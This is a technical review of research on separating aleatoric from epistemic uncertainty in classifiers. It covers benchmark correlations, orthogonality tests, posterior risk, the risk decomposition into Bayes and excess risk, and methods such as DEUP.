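Any ensemble can report separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates for an image. If the two always rise and fall together, a user who sees "mostly aleatoric" and takes a new photo is acting on little more information than the total uncertainty provides. Since at least 2022, researchers have tested whether the estimates move together, but they disagree about which tests are valid.

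### An early warning

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, extended Kendall and Gal's noisy-logit method from dropout to ensembles, DropConnect and Flipout. DropConnect switches off random weights instead of whole units, and Flipout samples each weight from its own Gaussian distribution. They reasoned that aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, so its estimate should not depend on the technique, whereas the epistemic estimate may.

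One study trained networks on FER+, a set of face photographs in which ten annotators judged the emotion on each face, and examined the five test images on which the annotators disagreed most. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates both varied with the uncertainty technique. One technique, Flipout, gave almost no epistemic uncertainty for any of the five images, even where its prediction was wrong. The study also fitted a curve whose noise grew steadily from left to right. Beyond the range of the training data, ensembles and Flipout gave a constant noise estimate, although the true noise kept growing.

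Five images are too few to show how often this happens or how large the effect is. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an aleatoric estimate describes only the data.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the first large test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They evaluated 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet, where one was unstable. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy split gives an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate for each image.

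Rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. For scores with a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, this means that the two estimates agree about 80% to 95% of the time on which of two random images is more uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

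Some of the correlation between the two estimates comes from the data. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a model also has less experience with ambiguous images. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how much correlation is inevitable by correlating each model's epistemic estimate with the entropy of labels from several human annotators, instead of with the model's aleatoric estimate. This correlation was at most 0.45, and they attributed the rest of the correlation between the two estimates to the decomposition formulas.

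The 0.45 is only a rough limit. Entropy computed from a handful of human labels per image is noisy, which lowers the correlation, while the epistemic estimate may respond to ambiguity, which would raise it. Still, the gap between 0.45 and 0.78 is wide, and another result also suggests that the two estimates measure overlapping things. Each did well at the task meant for the other. The aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic estimate was notably good at predicting where annotators disagreed.

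The benchmark also measured how well each method's uncertainty score matched the entropy of the human labels. Almost all rank correlations fell between about 0.37 and 0.46. Under the same bell-shaped assumption, a score with a correlation of 0.4 would order about 64% of image pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Annotators agree unanimously on many images, and these ties keep the correlation below 1 even for a perfect score, but nobody knows the exact maximum. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because for each method that outputs a distribution the benchmark used whichever of up to 14 scores performed best, which was not always the score meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty in theory.

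The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for how spread out the features are. Of the methods tested, it was the best at detecting corrupted images, and its scores had no correlation with human disagreement. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax classifier, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15. They think combining different estimators in this way is a promising way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

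The low correlation makes this pair of estimates look better than it is. The Mahalanobis detector was trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test. At the next severity level, ensembles outperformed it, and at the two highest levels it did worse than the ordinary classifier. A low correlation is also easy to achieve, since a random score has a correlation of about zero with any other score. It matters only if each score measures its own kind of uncertainty well, and a softmax classifier's score can still count patterns the classifier has not learned as noise.

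### Correlated estimates can both be right

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that a high correlation does not prove that the estimates fail to separate the two uncertainties. Suppose the night photographs in a collection are both blurry and rare. Their true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are then both higher than those of the other photographs, so even perfect estimates would be strongly correlated. The paper proves that if the true uncertainties correlate in a dataset, valid estimates of them must correlate too.

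The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the estimates measure different things. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would have a correlation of 1. De Jong and colleagues also call a high correlation on ImageNet a sign of a well-calibrated model. Their proof does not support this, because it shows only that the two estimates can correlate whether they are perfect or useless. It also doesn't explain why the estimates correlate so much more than the 0.45 deemed inevitable in the benchmark.

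They propose four conditions instead. Two are consistency conditions, which require each estimate to follow the true uncertainty of its own kind. The other two are orthogonality conditions, which require that neither estimate follow the other kind of uncertainty where the true uncertainties are unrelated. Mucsányi and colleagues had listed nearly the same conditions in an appendix. The newer work adds experiments that vary one kind of uncertainty at a time.

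Many evaluations check only consistency. They test whether the aleatoric estimate rises when noise is added and the epistemic estimate rises when training data is removed, and if both do, they conclude that the method separates the two. De Jong and colleagues call this the total uncertainty trap, because total uncertainty would pass both checks. For example, if the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are independent and have equal variance, their sum has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so a method that reported the sum as both estimates would seem consistent. Orthogonality checks, which compare each estimate with the other type of uncertainty, expose the problem because those correlations should be zero but are also 0.71.

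### Changing one uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues varied epistemic uncertainty by training models on 1% to 100% of a dataset. The labels are equally noisy at every dataset size, so the epistemic estimate should fall as the data grow and the aleatoric estimate should stay level. They varied aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples. The images stay the same, so the aleatoric estimate should rise as more labels are shuffled and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly level.

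Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so the experimenters use the error rate as a proxy. Using prediction difficulty as a proxy is safer here than usual because they know what made the predictions worse. They correlate each estimate, averaged over the test set, with the error rate. The table gives the results for deep ensembles with the entropy split.

| Estimate and experiment | Ideal | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
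|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, label noise varies | 1 | 0.927 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| Epistemic, dataset size varies | 1 | 0.958 | 0.734 | 0.974 |
| Epistemic, label noise varies | 0 | 0.312 | 0.985 | 0.015 (size only) |
| Aleatoric, dataset size varies | 0 | −0.902 | 0.904 | 0.947 (size only) |

For models trained from scratch, both estimates are consistent. On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate is also almost uncorrelated with label noise (0.015). Two other ways of splitting the same ensemble's predictions gave correlations of 0.687 and 0.635, so the choice of formula matters. The aleatoric estimate fails because its correlation with the error rate is 0.947 when only the amount of data changes.

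The ImageNet figures are weak evidence because they come from a single run with four noise levels and four dataset sizes. Correlation can also miss a change in an estimate. Epistemic estimates of 1, 2, 2 and 1 at four evenly spaced error rates would have zero correlation with the error rate, even though the estimate doubled and then halved. Nor does correlation measure the size of a change. If the aleatoric estimate rose linearly with the error rate, but only from 1.00 to 1.01 bits, the correlation would still be 1. The failure on dataset size is more convincing because it recurs in repeated runs on smaller datasets. Across CIFAR-10, clothing images, wine measurements and brain recordings, the dataset-size correlation had an average absolute value of 0.87 for deep ensembles.

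True epistemic uncertainty may also rise a little as label noise increases, because noisy label distributions are harder to learn from the same number of examples. With 100 labels, the standard error of an estimated probability is about 2 percentage points if the true probability is 95%, but about 5 points if it is 60%. Part of the 0.312 correlation could therefore reflect a real increase in epistemic uncertainty.

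De Jong and colleagues combine the four results into one score, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, which is the average distance from the ideal values. A perfect method scores 0, but very different methods can score 0.5. One is a method that reports total uncertainty as both estimates and follows the error rate perfectly, with errors of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Another is a method whose estimates are unrelated to anything, with errors of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

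Over the four smaller datasets, deep ensembles with the entropy split averaged 0.434, not far below that mark. Gaussian logits averaged between 0.507 and 0.729, depending on the technique, and their epistemic estimate had an average correlation above 0.9 with label noise for every technique. Flipout with the entropy split had the best average, 0.363, although Flipout had looked worst in 2022. The 2022 study used Flipout in several layers without a prior, while the later study used it only near the output and with a prior. The name of a technique is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular implementation separates the uncertainties.

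### Why the aleatoric estimate drifts with more data

The minus sign in the CIFAR-10 column means the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew and the error rate fell. But when Mucsányi and colleagues increased the training set from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the average aleatoric estimate of a deep ensemble fell from 0.235 to 0.084, and most other methods showed a similar fall. Wimmer and colleagues also saw mostly falling estimates, while JUCAL's developers found no systematic fall after calibration.

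Training time is a likely reason for the disagreement. De Jong and colleagues trained for proportionally more passes on smaller datasets, so a network trained on 1% of the images processed each one about 100 times as often as a network trained on all of them. With so much repetition, a network can memorise a small set of images and become overconfident, which lowers its aleatoric estimate. When De Jong and colleagues kept the number of passes fixed in a toy problem, the networks with little data learned too simple a boundary between the classes and gave higher aleatoric estimates.

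The noise in the data was the same in all these cases. The average entropy of the ensemble members measures how confident they are, which depends on how long they trained and on how much data. So if a team doubles its training set and the aleatoric estimate drops, the drop is not evidence that the new labels are cleaner.

### Pretrained models separate the two less well

Many classifiers start from weights pretrained on a larger dataset. De Jong and colleagues built an ensemble from three copies of one network pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimate became very small, and its correlation with label noise was 0.985, compared with 0.312 for the ensemble trained from scratch. The aleatoric estimate now fell as the amount of data increased. A plausible cause is that the members all started from the same weights, so their predictions differed little.

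The comparison is confounded because the pretrained ensemble had three large networks and the other had ten small ones. But a second group independently reached a similar result in a study of epistemic uncertainty for individual classes.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) divides the epistemic estimate among the classes. Each class's share is the variance of the members' probabilities for that class, divided by twice their mean. The shares add up to approximately the mutual information. For example, if two members predict 60/40 and 40/60, each class has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, so each contributes 0.01. The sum is 0.02 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.029 bits, which matches the exact value to three decimals. The approximation is worse when members disagree strongly. If they predict 100/0 and 0/100, it gives 0.72 bits, while the exact value is 1 bit.

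Dividing by the mean keeps the score from overlooking disagreement about rare classes. A class with an average probability of 1% can have a variance of at most about 0.01, however much the members disagree. This matters in screening for diabetic eye disease, where missing a severe case is much worse than a false alarm. Toure and Stephens had a model pass its most uncertain 20% of retinal photographs to a doctor. Among the severe cases it did not pass on, the model wrongly classified 34% as safe when images were ranked by mutual information and 30% when they were ranked by the scores for the severe classes. Ranking by the severe-class scores lost most of its advantage when dropout replaced their Bayesian network.

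They also tested whether label noise affects the epistemic score. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones and divided the percentage change in the epistemic score by the percentage change in the aleatoric estimate. For example, if the aleatoric estimate rises by 50% and the epistemic score by 10%, the ratio is 0.2. Unlike a correlation, this ratio reflects the size of the changes.

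For the main type of Bayesian network, trained from scratch, the ratio never exceeded 0.05, either for mutual information or for the sum of the class scores. With a second type of Bayesian network and with dropout, it averaged between 0.06 and 0.11 on clothing images. With a frozen pretrained network and only a Bayesian final part trained, it was between 0.74 and 1.97. At the upper end, the epistemic score's percentage increase was almost twice the aleatoric estimate's, although only the labels had become noisier.

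A small ratio does not prove that the epistemic score stayed constant. On clean data the aleatoric estimate can start close to zero, so it may rise by 1,000%, and a ratio of 0.04 would then mean that the epistemic score rose by 40%. The two setups also used different networks, so freezing may not explain the whole difference. Most importantly, the test covers only the epistemic score, so it does not show whether the aleatoric estimate responds to a shortage of data, which is where the ImageNet ensemble failed.

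Toure and Stephens suggest that the high correlations in the 2024 benchmark are due as much to its pretrained networks as to the formulas. That may partly explain the ImageNet results, but the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, and eleven of twelve still had correlations of at least 0.93. The benchmark compares images within one trained model, whereas the label-noise tests compare the averages of several models. An epistemic estimate can therefore have a stable average and still be highest on the same images as the aleatoric estimate.

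### Estimates against a known truth

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) used partly synthetic data in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* to compare estimates with the true uncertainty of each input. They kept the inputs of 13 real tables and generated a numerical target for each row from a random function plus noise of known variance. Because they chose the distribution of the functions, they could work out which functions were still plausible given a model's training sample.

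Their standard is posterior risk, the expected loss of a model's prediction averaged over all the functions that are still plausible. Suppose the true value at some input is equally likely to be 4 or 6, the noise has a variance of 1, and the model predicts 7. The expected squared error is 1 + (3² + 1²) / 2 = 6, which has three parts:

- The noise contributes 1, which is the aleatoric uncertainty.
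- The spread of the plausible values around their mean of 5 contributes 1.
- The distance between the prediction and that mean contributes 2² = 4. Wizgall and colleagues call this the deployment gap.

The spread and the gap add up to the epistemic uncertainty, 5. An ensemble whose members all predict 7 would give an estimate of zero. Measuring the error against the actual function has the opposite weakness. If the model predicted 6 and the true value were 6, its excess risk (the part of its expected loss above the noise) would be zero, but only by luck, because the training data could not rule out 4.

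They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, ten times each. The estimates' rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, which place a distribution over whole functions, did best on both. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, so the methods tended to miss errors in the model's prediction.

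Because the true uncertainties are known, the correlation between them can also be subtracted from the correlation between a method's two estimates. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. For a deep ensemble's two estimates the correlation was 0.36, slightly below the true value. It was 0.50 for dropout, 0.57 for an evidential network, and 1.00 for one method based on decision trees, which means its two estimates put the inputs in the same order. If epistemic uncertainty includes the deployment gap, the estimates of every one of these methods are more correlated than the true uncertainties, by 0.10 for the deep ensemble. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement, when measured against the spread, is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. They also found that methods with little excess correlation were not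 necessarily accurate.

The study casts doubt on a common test of epistemic estimates, the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. Models trained on white wines had to detect red ones. When the red wines lay far from the training data, the methods that did best were largely those with the most accurate epistemic estimates. This agreement disappeared when the researchers selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. The two best methods in the main comparison then had AUROCs of only 0.53 and 0.55. Success at detecting corrupted photographs, as in the 2024 benchmark, is therefore weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty in general.

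These results come from regression on tabular, partly artificial data, so the correlations and the ranking of methods do not transfer to image classifiers. A regression model can output a prediction and a noise level separately, and any noise level is possible for any prediction. In a classifier, the same probabilities give both, so the aleatoric correlations of up to 0.86 may be too optimistic for classifiers. The definition of posterior risk still applies because it also works with log loss. It also remains true that an observed correlation needs to be compared with the true one, and that disagreement between members cannot reveal an error they share.

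### What a user may infer from an aleatoric score

A high aleatoric score is some evidence of ambiguity among ordinary images scored by the same model. If a team can recheck only 500 of 10,000 labels, choosing the images with the highest scores should find more ambiguous ones than choosing at random. Many of the 500 will still be clear images, because the correlations between such scores and human disagreement are about 0.4.

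The score does not justify concluding that more training data would be useless. In de Jong and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, so part of the uncertainty counted as aleatoric was reducible. A low epistemic score alongside it adds little support for that conclusion, especially in a pretrained model, where the epistemic score may be low for every image.

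A high score may also mean that the image belongs to none of the classes. De Jong and colleagues left one class at a time out of training and tested whether each estimate could pick out the missing class. An aleatoric estimate that measured only noise should have an AUROC of about 0.5. For deep ensembles with the entropy split, the aleatoric estimate had an average AUROC of 0.743 and the epistemic estimate 0.741.

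Even when a high aleatoric score is correct, it is not a reason to keep the case from a doctor, because the doctor may have the patient's history as well as the scan.

A team that needs more than a rough ranking can test its own model by adding label noise and by shrinking the training set. Adding label noise to only some classes is a stricter test than adding the same noise to every class, because the score should rise for the noisy classes and stay level for the others. With the same noise in every class, a score that rises equally for all images will pass even if it does not distinguish noisy images from clean ones.

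## Why would a hard prediction indicate noisy data?

Nobody can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. If a well-trained classifier keeps failing on some group of inputs, their labels may be partly random too, so a team could look for noisy data by looking for high losses. This method needs only predictions and labels, not an ensemble or a second-order distribution. It relies on an identity that splits the expected loss into a part due to noise and a part due to the model.

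### Expected loss is noise plus model error

A classifier's pointwise risk is its expected loss on one input, averaged over the labels that the input could have. The Bayes risk is the lowest value any prediction could reach there, and the excess risk is the difference:

pointwise risk = Bayes risk + excess risk

The Bayes risk depends only on η(x) and the loss function, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The excess risk depends on the model and can't be negative, because no prediction has a lower expected loss than the Bayes risk. Expected difficulty is therefore an upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty, and equals it only when the excess risk is zero. The bound applies to the loss averaged over possible labels, and a single observed loss can fall below it. For example, a model that classifies the 60/40 smudge as a 4 has zero loss whenever the label is "4".

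Under 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the pointwise risk is the probability of an error, or 1 minus the η of the predicted class. The Bayes error is 1 − max η. The excess risk is therefore max η minus the η of the predicted class, which is zero when the model picks the most likely class, whatever probability the model gives it.

Under log loss, the pointwise risk is H(η) + KL(η‖p), the entropy of the label distribution plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label distribution and the prediction. The divergence is the excess risk, which is zero only if p(x) equals η(x).

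Suppose a model gives the smudge a 90% chance of being a 4, when the true probability is 60%. The model is wrong whenever the label is "9", which is 40% of the time, so its error rate equals the Bayes error. Its log loss is 0.15 bits when the label is "4" and 3.32 bits when it is "9". The average is 1.42 bits, compared with the label's entropy of 0.97 bits. In nats, the natural-logarithm units that most software uses, these two figures are 0.98 and 0.67. The table also gives the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others.

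| Loss | Pointwise risk | Bayes risk | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Log loss (bits) | 1.42 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Overconfidence does not affect the error rate, but picking the wrong class can raise it sharply, especially on clear inputs. Calling the smudge a 9 raises the error rate from 40% to 60%, while calling a clear 4 a 9 raises it from 0% to 100%. With only two classes, the hardest inputs cannot be the noisiest. If a model is wrong 90% of the time on some input, the other class has a probability of 90%, so the Bayes error is only 10%.

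The identity holds for many other losses. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024) derive it in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* for a family of losses whose excess risk is always a Bregman divergence, a type of distance that includes Kullback-Leibler divergence and squared distance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to numerical predictions. The posterior risk that Wizgall and colleagues used is an average of the same quantity. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) splits the Bayes risk into the part that disappears once a user clarifies an ambiguous request and the part that remains.

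### Error rate and entropy can disagree about noise

Even with a perfect model, the choice of loss can affect which inputs count as noisy. With two classes, Bayes error and entropy rank inputs in the same order because both increase with the probability of the less likely class, but with more classes the two rankings can differ.

A scrawl with a 65% chance of being a 4 and a 5% chance of being each of seven other digits has a lower Bayes error than the 60/40 smudge, 35% against 40%. But its entropy is 1.92 bits, almost twice the smudge's 0.97. Bayes error depends only on the probability of the most likely class, while entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

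Ranking inputs by Bayes error is better for finding out how often the best possible classifier would fail, and ranking them by entropy is better for finding out how much information the label would add. Because the two measures can order inputs differently, a team that ranks inputs by error rate and then checks the ranking against the entropy of human labels may find disagreement even if its model is perfect.

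### What the proxy assumes

The identity is true by definition, but nobody can compute its terms directly because the true distribution is unknown (*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2025). Inferring noise from difficulty therefore requires assuming that the labels are fresh draws from η(x), that excess risk is negligible or at least does not change the ranking, that test inputs resemble training inputs, and that one can estimate the error rate at an input.

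### Are the labels fresh draws from η(x)?

Difficulty has to be computed from labels produced by the same process whose noise is being measured. Suppose annotators randomly record 5% of clear 4s as 9s, and an expert then corrects the test set but not the training set. A model that correctly predicts "4" will make no errors on clear 4s in the test set, so difficulty measured there won't reflect the 5% noise in the training labels.

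Voting also changes the labeling process. If three annotators independently label the smudge, and each has a 60% chance of choosing "4", the majority will choose "4" 65% of the time. The Bayes error is then 35% for majority labels, compared with 40% for a single annotator's label.

The model must also not have trained on the labels, since it could have memorised them. This premise is the easiest to satisfy because it requires only held-out examples that the same annotators labelled in the same way.

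### Does excess risk leave the ranking intact?

Many uses of the proxy work even when the excess risk isn't zero. For example, a team choosing 500 labels to recheck only needs to rank the inputs correctly by noise, and prediction difficulty does this if the excess risk is the same for every input or rises with the noise.

Uniform overconfidence can therefore leave the ranking intact. If a model predicts 90/10 where the truth is 60/40, and 99/1 where the truth is 90/10, its expected log losses are 1.42 and 0.68 bits, compared with entropies of 0.97 and 0.47 bits. Both losses are too high, but their order is right. The ranking fails when the model's predictions are much more accurate for some inputs than for others. A smudge that the model correctly predicts as 60/40 has an expected loss of 0.97 bits, while a clear 4 that it predicts as 50/50 has a loss of 1 bit.

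A model's average loss does not show how much of that loss a better model could avoid. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could be almost perfect, if noise causes nearly all of that loss, or poor, if noise causes almost none of it.

Even a well-calibrated classifier can be uncertain about examples whose labels are not noisy. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) write that a classifier in practice models aleatoric uncertainty if it is well calibrated, but they require its confidence to be close to the true probability for every example, which is much stronger than ordinary calibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a calibrated model that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Everyone in one subgroup might have cancer, compared with only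 20% of the other.

If the subgroups are equally large, the model's average log loss is 0.97 bits, the same as a perfect model would have if everyone's risk were 60%. But the average entropy of the true risks is only 0.36 bits, so the other 0.61 bits are excess risk. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this the grouping loss, because it comes from giving the same score to inputs with different label distributions. Excess risk is the sum of the grouping loss and the loss from poor calibration.

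They also found a way to detect some of the grouping loss with ordinary labels. They take inputs with the same confidence, divide them into regions of feature space, and compare the label frequencies across regions. If the confidence is 0.7 everywhere but the frequencies are 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, the model is missing a difference between the regions. They found such losses in pretrained networks for images and text, especially when the test data differed from the training data. Since the method misses differences within a region, it gives only a lower bound on the loss, so it can show that there is excess risk but can't rule it out.

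*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) reaches a similar limit by a different argument. The entropy of p(x) is the classifier's own estimate of its log loss. The paper proves that a second model can predict that loss better essentially if and only if the classifier fails multicalibration, which means calibration within every subgroup that a chosen family of models can identify. So if a team trains a loss predictor and it beats the entropy, the classifier has excess risk. If it doesn't, there may still be excess risk in patterns that both models miss. For example, a loss predictor that can't distinguish bats from birds can't detect that a classifier's errors in a group of photos are all on bats.

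The premise that a hard prediction indicates noisy data is weakest where labels are clean. Kotelevskii and Panov note that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have little aleatoric uncertainty, so a classifier's errors on them are probably mostly excess risk.

### Do the test inputs resemble the training inputs?

A model's excess risk tends to be higher where it has seen few examples. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov et al., 2022) studies the case where the mix of inputs changes after training but η(x) stays the same for each input. The best possible classifier therefore stays the same, as does the Bayes risk at each input. But a trained model may approximate that classifier arbitrarily badly in regions that were rare in training.

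The method estimates both kinds of uncertainty from the training examples closest to an input in a network's feature space. With two classes, the aleatoric estimate is the less common class's share of these neighbours, η, with closer neighbours counting more. The epistemic estimate is about 1.6 times the standard error of η, which is the square root of η(1 − η)/n if all n neighbours count equally. The sum of the two estimates is an approximate upper bound on the expected error rate.

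For a given n, both estimates rise with the noise, so total difficulty ranks the inputs correctly, but the ranking can fail if n varies. An input with a 60/40 label distribution and 100 neighbours has estimates of 0.40 and 0.08, which add up to 0.48. An input with a 70/30 distribution and nine neighbours has estimates of 0.30 and 0.24, which add up to 0.54. The second input has cleaner labels but looks harder because the model has seen fewer examples like it.

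A held-out set sampled at random from the same data does not remove this problem, because rare inputs are rare there too. Inputs that belong to none of the classes have no meaningful η(x) for difficulty to approximate.

### Can anybody estimate the error rate at an input?

For a fixed prediction, the error rate at an input is 1 minus the η of the predicted class, so estimating the error rate is no easier than estimating that part of the label distribution directly. Each label is one draw, for which the prediction is either right or wrong. Estimating a 40% error rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1², or about 92 labels. A margin of 5 points takes about 369. Valdenegro-Toro notes that a true value for aleatoric uncertainty requires a special setup, with repeated measurements or several annotators.

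Most datasets have one label per image, and hardly any image occurs twice. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that if inputs never repeat, a confidence interval for the probability of a label cannot shrink towards zero width as the dataset grows, unless it relies on assumptions about the data.

To see why, suppose every label in one collection of images is a fair coin toss, while in another every image has a definite label, but the two labels are mixed so irregularly that no pattern predicts them. If no image appears twice, samples of any size from the two collections look alike. An interval that is valid for both can't settle around 50%, because the true probabilities in the second collection are all 0 or 1. Estimates of η(x) can still be good, but Barber's result shows that their accuracy depends on assumptions, such as similar inputs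 having similar label distributions.

Even a few repeated inputs can help. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, proved that the intervals can shrink if the number of possible inputs is small compared with the square of the sample size. For example, 10,000 random draws from a million equally common inputs contain about 50 matching pairs, although the sample misses about 99% of the inputs. That is too few pairs to estimate the label distribution at each input, but enough to measure how wrong a fitted model is on average.

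The calculation is simple when an input has two labels. Code "4" as 1 and "9" as 0, subtract the model's prediction from each label, and multiply the two differences. For the smudge with a prediction of 0.9, both labels are "4" 36% of the time, they differ 48% of the time, and both are "9" 16% of the time. The average product is

0.36 × 0.01 + 0.48 × (−0.09) + 0.16 × 0.81 = 0.09

This is (0.6 − 0.9)², the excess risk under squared error. The Brier score in the table counts it once for each class, which gives 0.18. The noise cancels because the two labels are independent. The average of the product over many images with two labels each estimates the model's average excess risk, but the product for any single image is useless as an estimate.

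### Pooling similar inputs

When each input has only one label, a team can use similar inputs in place of repeated labels. For example, it can take one label for each of 92 similar smudges, instead of 92 labels for one smudge, and count the errors. Grouping predictions by confidence and averaging over neighbours in feature space both do this. Training a second network to predict the loss has the same effect, because the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

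Pooling assumes that η(x) is nearly the same throughout the pool. If η(x) varies, the pool looks noisier than its members are on average. Kotelevskii and Panov note that Bayes risk is a concave function of η, so the Bayes risk of an average distribution is at least as high as the average Bayes risk. In the group with a predicted cancer risk of 60%, the pooled labels have a Bayes error of 40%, but the average for the two subgroups is 10%. Pooling by a network's features also makes the network's own confusions, such as bats with birds, look like noise.

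Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, show that a second label per example can help separate ambiguous cases from clear ones that the model can't tell apart. Suppose a model gives a large group of X-rays a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans might all be ambiguous, or half the patients might clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not. With one label per scan, the labels split 50/50 either way, so if the model can't distinguish the scans within the group, no amount of such data can show which explanation is right. But if two doctors independently label each scan, they will disagree on about half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

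Two labels per input are enough to estimate a pool's average noise under the Brier score, because the rate at which two independent labels disagree is the Brier score's Bayes risk. Entropy generally requires more labels per input. The guarantee Ahdritz and colleagues prove holds on average over all inputs with the same prediction, so it does not identify which scans in a mixed pool are ambiguous. They acknowledge that some labels can't be repeated, since a patient's health outcome, for example, happens only once.

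### DEUP treats difficulty as epistemic uncertainty

The same identity can support the opposite inference. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, use difficulty to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Their motive is that excess risk includes the errors that all of an ensemble's members share, which disagreement misses. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, has four steps when held-out data are available:

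1. Train the main model.
2. Record its loss on each held-out example.
3. Train a second model, the error predictor, to predict these losses, using squared error.
4. For a new input, subtract an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from the predicted loss. The remainder is the epistemic estimate.

Squared error is the right choice in step 3 because its average is lowest when the prediction equals the expected loss, which is the pointwise risk. The examples must be held out because losses on the training data are too small.

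Lahlou and colleagues offer three options for the aleatoric estimate in step 4. If the data have no noise, as in some simulations, the estimate is zero. If an experiment can be repeated on the same input, the estimate is the variance of the outcomes. If neither applies, they again set the estimate to zero and treat the whole predicted loss as a cautious overestimate of epistemic uncertainty. They recommend this last option mainly for ranking inputs, when there is no reason to think the noise varies much between them.

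They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier that also received photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The classifier made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so the correct answer for a house number was "no" to all ten, and the loss could be computed. To train the error predictor on unfamiliar inputs, they repeatedly trained models on eight of the ten classes and recorded the losses on the other two. The predictor received information about each image, including how common its features were in the training data and how uncertain another model was about it, but not the image itself.

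The rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the actual loss on house numbers was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.287 for dropout. DEUP and the ensemble were equally good at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, both with an AUROC of 0.933. An error predictor given only the raw image had a correlation of about 0.36, lower than the ensemble's, so much of DEUP's advantage came from its other inputs.

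The test is good evidence that a second model can learn to predict losses on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't test the subtraction, because Lahlou and colleagues ignored aleatoric uncertainty, which they said would take a human study to measure. Ignoring it was reasonable for house numbers, where the correct answer is certain and all the loss comes from the model. On ambiguous CIFAR-10 photographs, the same score would include noise in its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

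### One equation with two unknowns

If the expected loss on an image is 1 bit, the proxy attributes the whole bit to the data, whereas DEUP with the noise set to zero attributes it to the model, so the two call for different remedies.

Even if difficulty is only used to rank inputs, the two readings need conflicting assumptions. The proxy ranks inputs reliably by noise if excess risk is about the same for every input, and DEUP without subtraction ranks them reliably by excess risk if noise is about the same for every input. If both assumptions held, every input would be about equally hard and there would be nothing to rank. Both rankings can be right if noise and excess risk rise and fall together, but then difficulty can't separate them. Otherwise, either noise or excess risk has to be estimated separately.

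The model's softmax entropy is a convenient estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, but it can be badly wrong. When the model predicts 90/10 for the 60/40 smudge, its entropy is 0.47 bits. Subtracting this from the expected loss of 1.42 bits gives an epistemic estimate of 0.95 bits, more than twice the true value of 0.45. When the model predicts 50/50 for a clear 4, the loss and the entropy are both 1 bit, so the epistemic estimate is zero even though all the uncertainty is epistemic.

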